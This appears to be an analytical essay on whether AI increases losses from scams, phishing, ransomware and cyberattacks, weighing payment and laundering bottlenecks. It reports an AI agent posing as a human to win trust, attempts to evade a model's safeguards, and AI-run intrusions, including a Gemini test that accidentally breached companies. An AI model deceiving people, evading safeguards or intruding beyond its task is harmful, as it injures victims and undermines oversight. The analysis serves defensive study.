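Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners with little money may send most of the Nigerian emails and rarely succeed, while a few better-funded scammers earn more with other stories. If so, Herley is wrong about why the emails are absurd. The break-even condition would still hold, since it depends only on costs and gains.

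### Inside the scam compounds

Romance-baiting scams depend on long conversations more than any other scams. A scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months, then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency investment site. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers have been trafficked and are forced to work.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with 145 scam insiders, held between 2022 and 2025. They included 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 people in other roles, such as manager, money launderer or AI specialist. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% contacted targets and gained their trust. The other 13% handled management, the final push for money, laundering and the technical systems.

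These workers often open with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number, which is much more plausible than a story about a trapped fortune. Under Herley's model, we would expect this where labour is cheap. The workers then do the sorting by hand that the absurd email does automatically, dropping people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. If conversation became even cheaper, it would be worth continuing with some of the people they now drop.

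All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said scam workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. A minority described trials in which one worker used AI to chat with several victims at once. None of them said AI ran the whole trust-building stage, and the main reason they gave was that trafficked workers still cost less than a model.

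A rough calculation suggests that this may not last. If a worker keeps up 30 conversations, each needing 50 replies a day, and a model has to read 4,000 tokens of earlier messages before each reply, the model would read six million tokens a day. At OpenAI's price of $2.50 per million tokens for GPT-5.4, replacing the worker would cost $15 a day, plus a little for the text the model writes. Zhang and colleagues also give a price of $0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, which would bring the cost down to $4.50. A compound that pays its workers nothing still has to recruit, feed and guard them, which could easily cost more than $4.50 a day per worker but less than $15.

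### A week with an AI friend

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could build trust on its own. They told volunteers from a university community to expect a week of text chats with two new people. One partner was a human the researchers had trained in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent posing as a human. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

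Only 22 people completed the trial, so the 46% and 18% rates represent about ten people and four people. The AI recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app and gave different reasons for installing it, so some of the gap may come from the apps. The human partners also had only six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice.

The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial left out the stage at which most real targets ignore the first message or soon stop answering. Installing a free app also costs nothing, while victims of the real scam often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The trial is good evidence that AI can keep up a friendly deception for a week, but it provides very little evidence about how much money AI could get out of anyone.

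Even if AI fully automated these conversations, the division would still need the other 13% of its staff. By the cost-share formula, if everyone cost the same and AI could do none of the remaining work, free conversation would let the division handle at most 1/0.13, or 7.7, times as many victims. To reach that limit, it would have to spend all its savings on senior staff, expanding from about 39 of them to 300. If it can't find more senior staff and the current ones are already busy, the number of victims won't rise at all. Senior staff probably also cost more than trafficked workers. If they accounted for 40% of the budget, the limit would fall to 2.5 times as many victims.

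Losses could still rise if senior staff picked the richest candidates. We also don't know how long the final stage will need people. Insiders consistently said that syndicates give this stage to their most skilled operators, since one mistake can waste weeks of work, and Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing it. But in one experiment, AI raised more money than professional fundraisers, although the listeners were giving away only part of a £1 bonus.

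### Phishing trials: clicks and money

Phishing needs less conversation, and researchers have tested it on many more people. But their trials mostly count clicks on a link, and several more steps must follow a click before the target loses anything.

In small trials, AI writes phishing emails that work as well as those by human experts. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent emails to 101 recruited participants. Personalized emails that AI researched and wrote without help got 54% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts had the same click rate, and control emails got 12%.

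In a real workplace the rates were much lower, and a researcher did better than AI at personalizing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 7,741 university employees, run as part of the university's security training. When AI personalized the emails from public information, 10.0% of recipients clicked. When a researcher personalized them by hand, 24.2% of 99 recipients clicked. Generic emails got about 4%, whether a person or AI wrote them.

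The researchers conclude that personalization by AI almost tripled the click rate, but they compared different groups of people. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online, who couldn't have received a personalized one. Among employees who did have such information, generic AI-written emails had click rates of 5.6% to 7.6%, so personalization raised clicks by about half among comparable people. This estimate is also uncertain because each group had only about 100 people.

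AI's main advantage was cost. Each AI email cost about three cents, while the researcher needed seven minutes for each of his, or $3.50 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. Dividing these costs by the click rates gives about 30 cents per click for AI and $14.50 for the human. If an average click is worth $2 to a fraudster, AI emails are profitable and human-written ones are not, even though the human's emails got clicks more often. Personalized phishing can therefore be profitable even against ordinary employees.

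The university let the test emails past its spam filter, which raised the click rates because more emails arrived than a criminal could expect. It had also warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful and less likely to click. The researchers used only models they could run on their own hardware, and a stronger model might do better.

Data from real attacks show that criminals have adopted AI, but not how much they earn from it. According to Columbia Engineering, researchers at Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks looked for signs of AI writing in malicious emails that Barracuda had detected. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam, but only about 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to divert a company's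 payment. Attackers mainly used AI to correct and polish their emails, not to try new strategies. Since Barracuda had caught all of these emails, the study can't show whether polished ones get through more often.

### What victims report to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $20.877 billion in losses in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million in losses, or about 4% of the total, including $632 million from investment fraud.

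AI's role could be larger than this 4% suggests. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it refers to AI, so it misses victims who didn't notice that AI was used. All 34 recent insiders in the romance-baiting study said workers used ChatGPT daily, yet only 6% of investment fraud complaints mention AI. Many victims also never complain to the FBI. On the other hand, the FBI may count some scams that didn't use AI, because someone who lost money to a fake company that promised profits from AI trading would probably mention AI.

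The FBI says that many victims don't realize how much AI may be involved. As evidence, it cites the gap between AI-related investment losses and total investment losses, which exceeded $8 billion. The FBI is very likely right, but the gap alone can't prove it, because it would be just as wide if most scammers didn't use AI.

Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would not show how much AI added to losses, because a syndicate without ChatGPT might have hired a translator and stolen just as much. Suppose criminals used AI in scams that made up half of all reported losses, about $10.4 billion, and stole 10% more in those scams as a result. AI would then have added about $950 million. If they used AI only in the cases where the complaint mentions it, and none of those crimes would have happened otherwise, it would have added $893 million. The two estimates are close even though they assume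 very different things about how criminals use AI.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. Most of the difference arises because so many of these complaints concern investment fraud, where losses are large anyway, rather than because AI increases the loss from each fraud. Within investment fraud, complaints that mention AI averaged $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all complaints. In romance fraud, the average was lower when victims mentioned AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000.

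Trends over time don't settle the question either. Total reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, then doubled by 2025. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Reported losses grew by 49% to 64% a year before its release and by 21% to 33% a year after it, so growth did not speed up when AI became widely available. But the pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom probably inflated the earlier growth, and the later growth might have been even slower without AI. Nobody counts all scam attempts, so we also can't tell whether success per attempt has fallen, as the bottleneck model predicts.

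### Wary people, filters and savings

People seem to learn to recognize standard phishing. In two training exercises at Czybik and colleagues' university in 2024, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked. When the later experiment used a similar email, 4.1% clicked, although staff holidays and unused accounts may explain part of the drop.

Personalization weakens this protection. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails based on public social media data less suspicious than real phishing emails. Personalization was weak in seven of the ten AI emails rated most suspicious, but in only two of the ten rated least suspicious. But more personal information doesn't always help the attacker. The university employees with the most information online clicked on only 6.3% of personalized AI emails, about half the rate of the others. The emails they received contained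 fewer concrete details, perhaps because the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely.

Filters stop many bulk emails, but they have little to detect in a friendly chat. Gressel and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a content filter from Meta, on scam conversations they had generated with AI. It flagged 97.6% of fake tax demands but didn't correctly identify any of the 250 romance-baiting conversations. Those conversations covered only the stages before anyone asks for money, when the messages look like ordinary friendship. The researchers suggest looking at how a conversation develops over weeks, for example whether intimacy grows quickly and the conversation then turns to investments.

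The pool of people with savings is also finite. People aged 60 and over filed a fifth of the complaints to the FBI in 2025 but reported 37% of the losses. They lost an average of $38,500 each, compared with about $2,100 for complainants under 20. Sending cheap messages to millions more teenagers would therefore bring in little money. But scammers show no sign yet of running out of older victims, whose reported losses rose 59% in a year.

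Cheap conversation also makes poorer people profitable to defraud. If a conversation costs $50, someone with $300 to lose is worth pursuing only if the chance of success is above 17%. At $1 a conversation, a chance of one in 300 is enough. These victims would add little to total losses, but total losses are a poor measure of this kind of harm, because someone whose entire savings are $300 may suffer as much from losing them as a retired person who loses $30,000.

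Herley suggested wasting scammers' time as a defence. Volunteers called scambaiters pretend to be gullible and keep scammers talking, so that real victims make up a smaller share of the people who reply. This can help disproportionately when victims are already rare. In one of Herley's examples, making victims ten times rarer cuts the number a scammer can profitably attack about a thousandfold, because he has to be much more selective.

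AI weakens this defence during the trust-building stage because, on the earlier assumptions, a model could talk to a fake victim all day for about 50 cents. But a fake victim who reaches the final stage still takes up a senior operator's time, and defenders can use AI to play thousands of them at the same low price.

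## Payment and laundering as limits on fraud and extortion

A fraudster who has stolen a password or won a victim's trust still has to move the money where nobody can recover it. A more fluent message doesn't help the fraudster keep a bank account open. Studies from before generative AI suggest that the difficulty of cashing out often limited what online criminals could earn, but criminals have since found ways around some of the obstacles.

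### Stolen passwords and borrowed accounts

American rules limit most consumers' losses from a stolen bank password to $50, and many banks refund everything. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, infer from this that emptying an account with a stolen password is hard. If anyone with a password could send money away irreversibly and without a trace, dishonest customers could send their savings to themselves, blame a thief and claim a refund. Banks can afford the guarantee only if they can reverse such transfers or tell who made them. The paper cites five thefts from businesses in which banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of $5 million. A journalist collected these cases, so they may not be typical.

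Thieves therefore rely on money mules, whom they often recruit with fake job offers. In one example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 through a service that can't reverse the payment. When the victim complains, the bank refunds him and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who loses the $8,100 that went to the thief.

Passwords are far easier to get than money mules. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. If each mule handled one transfer, using a year's worth of those passwords would take that many mules. The technology company Cisco estimated in 2010 that stolen credentials might outnumber the transfers mules could handle by 10,000 to one. At close to that ratio, thefts would double if the number of mules doubled, but would increase by almost nothing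 if AI doubled the number of stolen passwords.

AI might help criminals recruit mules, though, because a language model can write a job offer and answer an applicant's questions as easily as it can write to a victim. The argument also covers only thefts that the account holder didn't authorize. In an investment scam, the victim sends the money herself, which puts her in much the same position as the mule. Florêncio and Herley limit their conclusions to password theft from American consumers, which excludes investment fraud.

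### Twenty-eight orders from 350 million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that was already sending spam, and changed the links in some of its emails. People who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The site returned an error at the checkout, so they took no payments and counted each attempt to buy as a sale.

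Over 26 days, Storm tried to send 347.6 million of these emails. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something. Their orders came to $2,731.88, or almost $100 each. At the going rate of just under $80 per million emails, delivery would have cost about $1,000 per order. The researchers suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so didn't pay that rate.

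The low rate of one order per 12 million emails doesn't imply a fixed cap on sales. If better emails had brought ten times as many equally interested visitors, the site would have had about 280 orders. The extra visitors would probably have been less interested, but Kanich and colleagues didn't test this. They also warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

The same study suggests that getting people to pay is much harder than getting them to click. Storm also sent fake greeting-card emails to spread its software, and the researchers replaced that software with a harmless program. About one in 12 visitors to the greeting-card site ran the program, while only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything. The two sites attracted different people, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason not to count clicks in phishing trials as losses.

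### Three banks

Spammers who sell goods need a bank that will accept card payments for them. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the businesses behind spam for medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, grouped the sites by seller, and made more than 100 purchases to find out which banks took the money. Three banks handled payment for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

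The researchers judged each possible target by how easily spammers could replace it. A new web address cost under a dollar, and spammers could rent new servers on demand. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted such customers. The researchers made follow-up purchases over the next four months and found only one new bank. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks they had identified.

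These banks could presumably have processed many more orders, so cheaper or better spam would still have increased sales, whereas a shortage of mules caps thefts. The banks mattered because defenders could stop a large share of the business by acting against very few companies. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) doubted that closing them would end spam, since spammers had recovered from serious setbacks before.

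McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Priceless* when brand owners began reporting sellers' merchant accounts to Visa and MasterCard. The researchers made test purchases from 40 sales operations over two years and obtained records of which accounts had drawn complaints. An account usually went out of use within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows the outcome of the researchers' next order from the same seller after that happened.

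| Type of seller | Accounts | Next order went through a different bank | Next order failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint | 141 | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, complaint | 32 | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 50% | 38% |

Complaints made pharmacies change banks but did not make them more likely to stop taking orders. Software sellers were about twice as likely to fail after a complaint, but this estimate is based on only six failed orders. In late 2011, one software operation announced that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum user wrote that all the others had closed too. McCoy and colleagues attribute these results to a campaign that covered every software seller and targeted each new account the sellers opened.

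The surviving sellers adapted. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that had complained. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to screen out investigators, but this drove away real customers, and one marketer said that only about 10% of his orders now went through. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), rogue payment processors had built systems to detect the test purchases that investigators rely on.

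### Ransomware: more attacks, similar revenue

Ransomware locks an organization's files until the organization pays, and many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it. Victims' willingness to pay is a demand-side limit, because a gang earns nothing from those who refuse. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis publishes the best-known estimates of ransom payments. The figures below come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* and TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*.

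| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks claimed by gangs (2024 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share of victims who paid | 63.8% | 28.8% |
| Median payment | $12,738 | $59,556 |
| Total paid | $892 million | $820 million, expected to reach $900 million |

Attacks have clearly grown faster than revenue. The apparent 8% fall in revenue will probably disappear, because Chainalysis keeps finding more payments after a year ends. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, so comparing the first estimates for each year gives a rise of about 1%. If the 2025 total reaches $900 million, revenue per claimed attack will have fallen by about a third. The count of claimed attacks is imperfect because gangs sometimes relist old victims or copy names from other gangs' lists.

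Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, also reports a fall in the share of victims who pay. *Ransomware payments hit record low* (Paganini, 2025) reports that 23% paid in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest rate Coveware had recorded. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (Coveware, 2026) reports that the rate had fallen further by the second quarter of 2026, when only 15% paid if the attackers had stolen data without locking files. But Coveware's rate for early 2024 was 28%, far below the 63.8% that Chainalysis gives for that year.

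Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) casts doubt on the decline in payment rates. The security company Sophos commissioned a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organizations had been attacked in the past year. Of those whose files the attackers had locked, 48% paid, close to the four-year average of about 50%. Part of the gap between this rate and Coveware's comes from which victims are counted. Attackers locked files in 56% of cases, so if nobody else paid, only 27% of all the organizations attacked did. That would explain a difference in level, but not why Coveware's rate has fallen for six years while Sophos' rate has barely changed.

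### What AI added to ransomware

The Chainalysis figures fit the bottleneck model, but they could also arise if every additional attack were profitable. Victims may have become less willing to pay for reasons unrelated to the number of attacks, such as better backups. In that case, gangs would have earned about $600 million in 2025 with as many attacks as in 2024, and the additional attacks brought in the other $300 million. But if the additional attacks came mostly from weak gangs that nobody paid, they brought in almost nothing.

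None of these series records whether the attackers used AI, so they can't show how many of the additional attacks AI caused. The fall in payment rates is easier to explain without AI. The decline in Coveware's figures began before ChatGPT existed, and the company credits security teams, police and legal specialists, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*. Large companies have also learned that paying rarely stops a leak. Sanctions make it illegal to pay some groups, but no published rate separates their effect from that of backups or policing.

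Gangs can also get more victims to pay by demanding less. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang attacked record numbers of mostly mid-sized companies in July and August 2025 after finding a software flaw it could exploit. Akira generally demanded less than other gangs, and a higher share of its victims than average paid. This is evidence that attacking many companies for smaller ransoms can be profitable when each attack is cheap. If AI lowers the cost of an attack, demands that were once too small to be worthwhile may become profitable.

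Refusing to pay limits the gang's income more than the victim's losses. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident, 11% more than a year earlier. The average payment among Coveware's clients in late 2025 was about $377,000. The samples differ, but recovery probably costs many victims more than the ransom would have. So if attacks rise by half while ransom revenue stays level, total harm could still rise by nearly half. Over several years, lower profits might lead some gangs to stop, but there is no sign of this yet in the number of claimed attacks.

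### Cryptocurrency and laundering for hire

Ransomware gangs don't need a merchant bank because victims pay them in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the transfer. The software sellers that lost their card processing around 2012 also tried Bitcoin, unsuccessfully. Their customers could shop elsewhere, while a hospital with locked files has much more reason to learn how to buy cryptocurrency. The gang still has to convert the cryptocurrency into money it can spend, usually through an exchange, which may freeze the funds.

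Criminals can now hire specialists to launder their money. Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, and had grown from a handful of active wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) also describes vendors that sold laundering services through Huione, a Cambodian group. Cryptocurrency ransoms were common long before ChatGPT. The laundering networks grew in the same years as generative AI, but these figures don't show a link between the two.

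Ransom payments equal only about 1% of the money laundered, so a shortage of laundering capacity is unlikely to limit them. The $82 billion total is less informative about scams, which involve much larger sums, because it could be well within the networks' capacity or close to their limit. Launderers' fees would be a better guide, just as the low prices of stolen passwords suggested that emptying accounts was the hard part. Florêncio and Herley cautioned, however, that the password prices were asking prices and that nobody had observed an actual sale.

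AI-made identity documents might weaken the remaining controls on opening bank accounts. When Florêncio and Herley wrote, opening an American account under a false name required visiting a branch with identification, but many banks now accept photographs of documents online. A thief who can make five transfers before a bank freezes an account needs a new account for every five thefts, so cheap forgeries could be worth using even if banks reject many of them. The laundering totals don't measure how many accounts criminals have opened with AI-made documents.

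### Where pressure works

Spammers can offset a filter that stops half of their messages by sending twice as many, which costs little once writing and sending are automated. Closing a merchant account stops every sale that depends on it, however many messages go out. It can also be cheap. McCoy and colleagues put the cost of a test purchase at a few tens of dollars, whereas a seller forced to change banks could lose more than $1 million that the old bank had withheld to cover refunds.

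The advantage lasts only until the criminals find a replacement. Police pressure pushed LockBit from first place to 35th in Cisco Talos' ranking of the most active ransomware groups, *Ransomware in 2025*, but another gang, Qilin, took first place and named more than 40 victims in almost every month of the year. Laundering also looks less concentrated than spam payments were in 2010. Chinese-language networks handled about a fifth of the money laundered in 2025, so closing all of them would still have left the channels that handled the rest.

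## Cyberattacks: from a found flaw to a harmed victim

By the time a hospital can refuse to pay a ransom, the attackers are already in its computers, and they may have got in without anyone's cooperation. An attack that needs only a software flaw isn't limited by how much attention people have or how suspicious they become. If ten thousand servers run the same faulty program, an attack that works on one will usually work on the others until their owners fix them.

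Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 breaches up to autumn 2025, found that people still played a part in 62% of them. Among the breaches where investigators knew how the attackers got in, 31% began with a software flaw, more than with any other method.

### The steps of an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner doesn't allow, such as read private files. An exploit is a working method for using the flaw, usually a piece of code. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. The software's maker writes the patch, but it protects only the owners who install it.

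To harm a victim through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw, turn it into a working exploit, reach a system that still has the flaw, move from there to something valuable, and gain from it. The first two steps are production, and an attacker can skip them by reusing someone else's exploit. At the last step, the need to collect and launder payments limits criminals who want money, but not a government that wants to steal secrets or shut down a power station.

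### Many flaws, few attacks

Even before AI could find software flaws, attackers ignored most of the published ones. Datamation's *55 Software Vulnerabilities Reported Every Day* cites Cisco research that found 62% of published flaws had less than a 1% chance of exploitation and only 5% had more than a 10% chance. The pattern still held in 2025. Roytman, of Empirical Security, told longform.social that about 48,000 flaws became public that year and that about 700 of them, or 1.5%, showed evidence of real attacks.

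Attackers keep using an old exploit while thousands of companies have not installed the patch, because a new one would cost money and add few victims. Cisco Talos' *2025 Talos Year in Review* ranked a flaw disclosed 12 years earlier seventh among the year's targets. The flaw in first place had been public for only three weeks, so attackers also adopt a new flaw quickly when it is good enough. Many attackers concentrate on the same few flaws. According to CyberScoop, each of the 50 flaws that the security company VulnCheck singled out for 2025 had at least 20 working public exploits.

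Most of the unused flaws were probably not worth attacking, because they were in obscure programs or gave an intruder very little. Attackers could therefore still be short of good flaws. If the flaws instead went unused because of a bottleneck later in the attack, as stolen passwords did when there were too few money mules, a tool that only finds more flaws should add little harm.

### What changed in 2026

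The number of published flaws has since risen very fast, largely because AI now finds them. Two counts compare that rise with the number of flaws attackers used. The first is in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck study (Garrity, 2026). Cisco Talos made the second, using a list of exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* reports the Talos results (Hinton, 2026).

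| Comparison | Published flaws | Flaws used in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos, October 2026 against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |

In both, exploitation grew between a fifth and a third as fast as publication. Exploitation rose more steeply in Google's figures. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures went from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, they would exploit about 212 in 2026, an increase of two-thirds. CISA had added 324 flaws to its list by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 that KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) gives for 2025.

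VulnCheck's list is much longer than CISA's, with 495 newly exploited flaws in six months. The company runs decoy machines with real flaws and watches for attacks. Of the 61 newly exploited flaws it saw attackers use on these machines, only 12 were on CISA's list.

The share of published flaws that attackers use fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. This is not the falling success rate that the bottleneck model predicts, because a published flaw is not an attempted attack. People who want flaws fixed publish most of them. Microsoft averaged about 100 advisories a month before June 2026 and issued 1,415 in October, one of them for a flaw that attackers had already exploited. If defenders report a thousand flaws that no criminal would use, the share drops even if criminals exploit as many flaws as before. The number of exploited flaws is more informative, and it rises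 in every one of these counts.

It may also rise further, since attackers often start exploiting a flaw years after it is published. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of Garrity's study, 11% of the newly exploited flaws had been public for more than four years. Attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws published in 2026.

### Faster attacks

Garrity, of VulnCheck, found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which draws on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports an average of about minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began about a week before the patch existed. The two figures can be partly reconciled, because a few flaws that spies exploited in secret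 for months can pull an average below zero, while Garrity's median includes many old flaws that were attacked for the first time.

A falling median doesn't prove that attackers have sped up everywhere. They exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same as VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025. But Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws under attack rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Attackers could therefore be shifting towards the most damaging flaws even though the total is steady.

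None of these figures counts victims. One exploited flaw may have let attackers into a single ministry or into ten thousand shops. Verizon and Mandiant study individual break-ins, but their latest data end in 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI released their strongest models. In Verizon's data, exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% of known entry points within a year. This larger share doesn't necessarily mean that breaches became more common. Verizon's researchers think slow patching explains the change better than AI does, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026). Kutscher likewise does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Both judgments are about 2025 and could already be out of date.

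### How far AI has loosened production

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same underlying model. The price was less than half that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to selected partners in April. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards block offensive work. Mythos went to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic says models of this class excel at finding and exploiting flaws and can carry out other parts of an attack, including movement inside a network. It concludes that they can make attacks "substantially easier and cheaper to commit". OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its model Astra.

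So AI has made more than the first step easier. Someone with unrestricted access to such a model needs much less skill for most of the steps, and the main limit becomes access. In Anthropic's tests, Fable made no progress on offensive tasks with its safeguards on, but these tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way past them and didn't find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible, and aims to make evasion slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they do it at scale. This makes attacks with Fable harder but doesn't affect attackers who use another company's model.

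Attackers' actual use of AI up to late 2025 was much less impressive. Verizon found that the median attacker group sought AI's help with 15 known techniques, and some with 40 or 50. Most of the malicious software they developed with AI did things that existing programs already did, with a median of 55 earlier examples. Less than 2.5% of it involved techniques with one earlier example or none. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this is throughput uplift rather than capability uplift, because AI saved time for criminals who could have downloaded an existing program but gave them hardly any new ability.

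The number of exploits in circulation is a poor measure of danger, partly because some of them don't work. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025, and attributes much of the year's growth to AI-generated code, including code that was misleading or did nothing. Roytman's figure for flaws with public exploit code that year is under 3,000. The two counts must measure different things, and worthless code may account for part of the gap.

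Zero-day attacks, which begin before a patch exists, would be a clearer sign of new ability, because the attacker can't copy a published exploit. Google counted 100 flaws used in such attacks in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Google GTIG*. Those numbers show no surge from AI. Google's researchers attribute most of the 2026 rise to fast attacks using known, serious flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They think AI may help attackers more with turning a published flaw into a working exploit than with finding an unknown one.

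### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

Garrity checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), close to the rate for all flaws. He concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely than others to lead to attacks, and that claims about AI's danger in this field go beyond the evidence. However, Google's analysis suggests that AI-found flaws are more severe, because they are more likely to let an attacker run code on a remote machine (Kovacs 2026, *Google*).

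Fourteen cases are too few to settle the matter. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, or from half the usual rate to one and a half times it. The sample also includes only flaws that researchers reported and took credit for, and a criminal who finds a flaw with AI has every reason to keep quiet about it. Garrity's result is therefore reassuring about the flaws defenders find but provides almost no evidence about those attackers find.

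### Intrusions that AI carried out

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only a few of the decisions, and the group got into a small number of its targets. A success rate of one in ten, for example, would yield only three victims from a fixed list of 30, but an attacker who can cheaply add targets could reach many more.

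By the cost-share formula, a team that automates 80% of its work can attack five times as many targets with the same staff, and automating 90% raises that to ten times. These are upper limits because the formula counts only hours of work and assumes that the next 270 targets are as valuable and as weakly defended as the first 30.

AI-run attacks that involve unknown flaws came to light in 2026. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that in May, Google said it had disrupted a group that used an AI model to find a zero-day flaw and planned to exploit it on a mass scale. Google thinks it may have stopped the operation before it began, so the yield was probably zero, but the first two steps of the chain had succeeded. In November, CISA added to its list a flaw in MONAI Label, a program for annotating medical images. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents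 Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents had exploited the flaw before anyone else knew of it and gained full control of the machine. This is the kind of capability uplift missing from the 2025 data, unless the people behind the agents could have found the flaw themselves.

Google disclosed in September 2026 that its Gemini model had accidentally breached three companies during a security test. Nobody stood to gain from those intrusions, but they are evidence that a model can get into real organizations, whose defences benchmarks may not imitate well. That same autumn, Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous operations. It also advertised Google's own AI defence product, so its wording deserves some caution.

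### The Binance theft

In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, nearly eight times what all known ransomware victims paid in 2025. American investigators blamed North Korea. Binance described a months-long intrusion in which a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and its internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets, EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports. By the end of the month Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets, though this does not mean it recovered the money from the thieves. Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (2026) reports that the company also rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials.

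Whether this was an AI attack depends on the definition. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. On that reading, AI contributed because Binance had installed a new tool that intruders could take over, and cheaper production of attacks had little to do with it.

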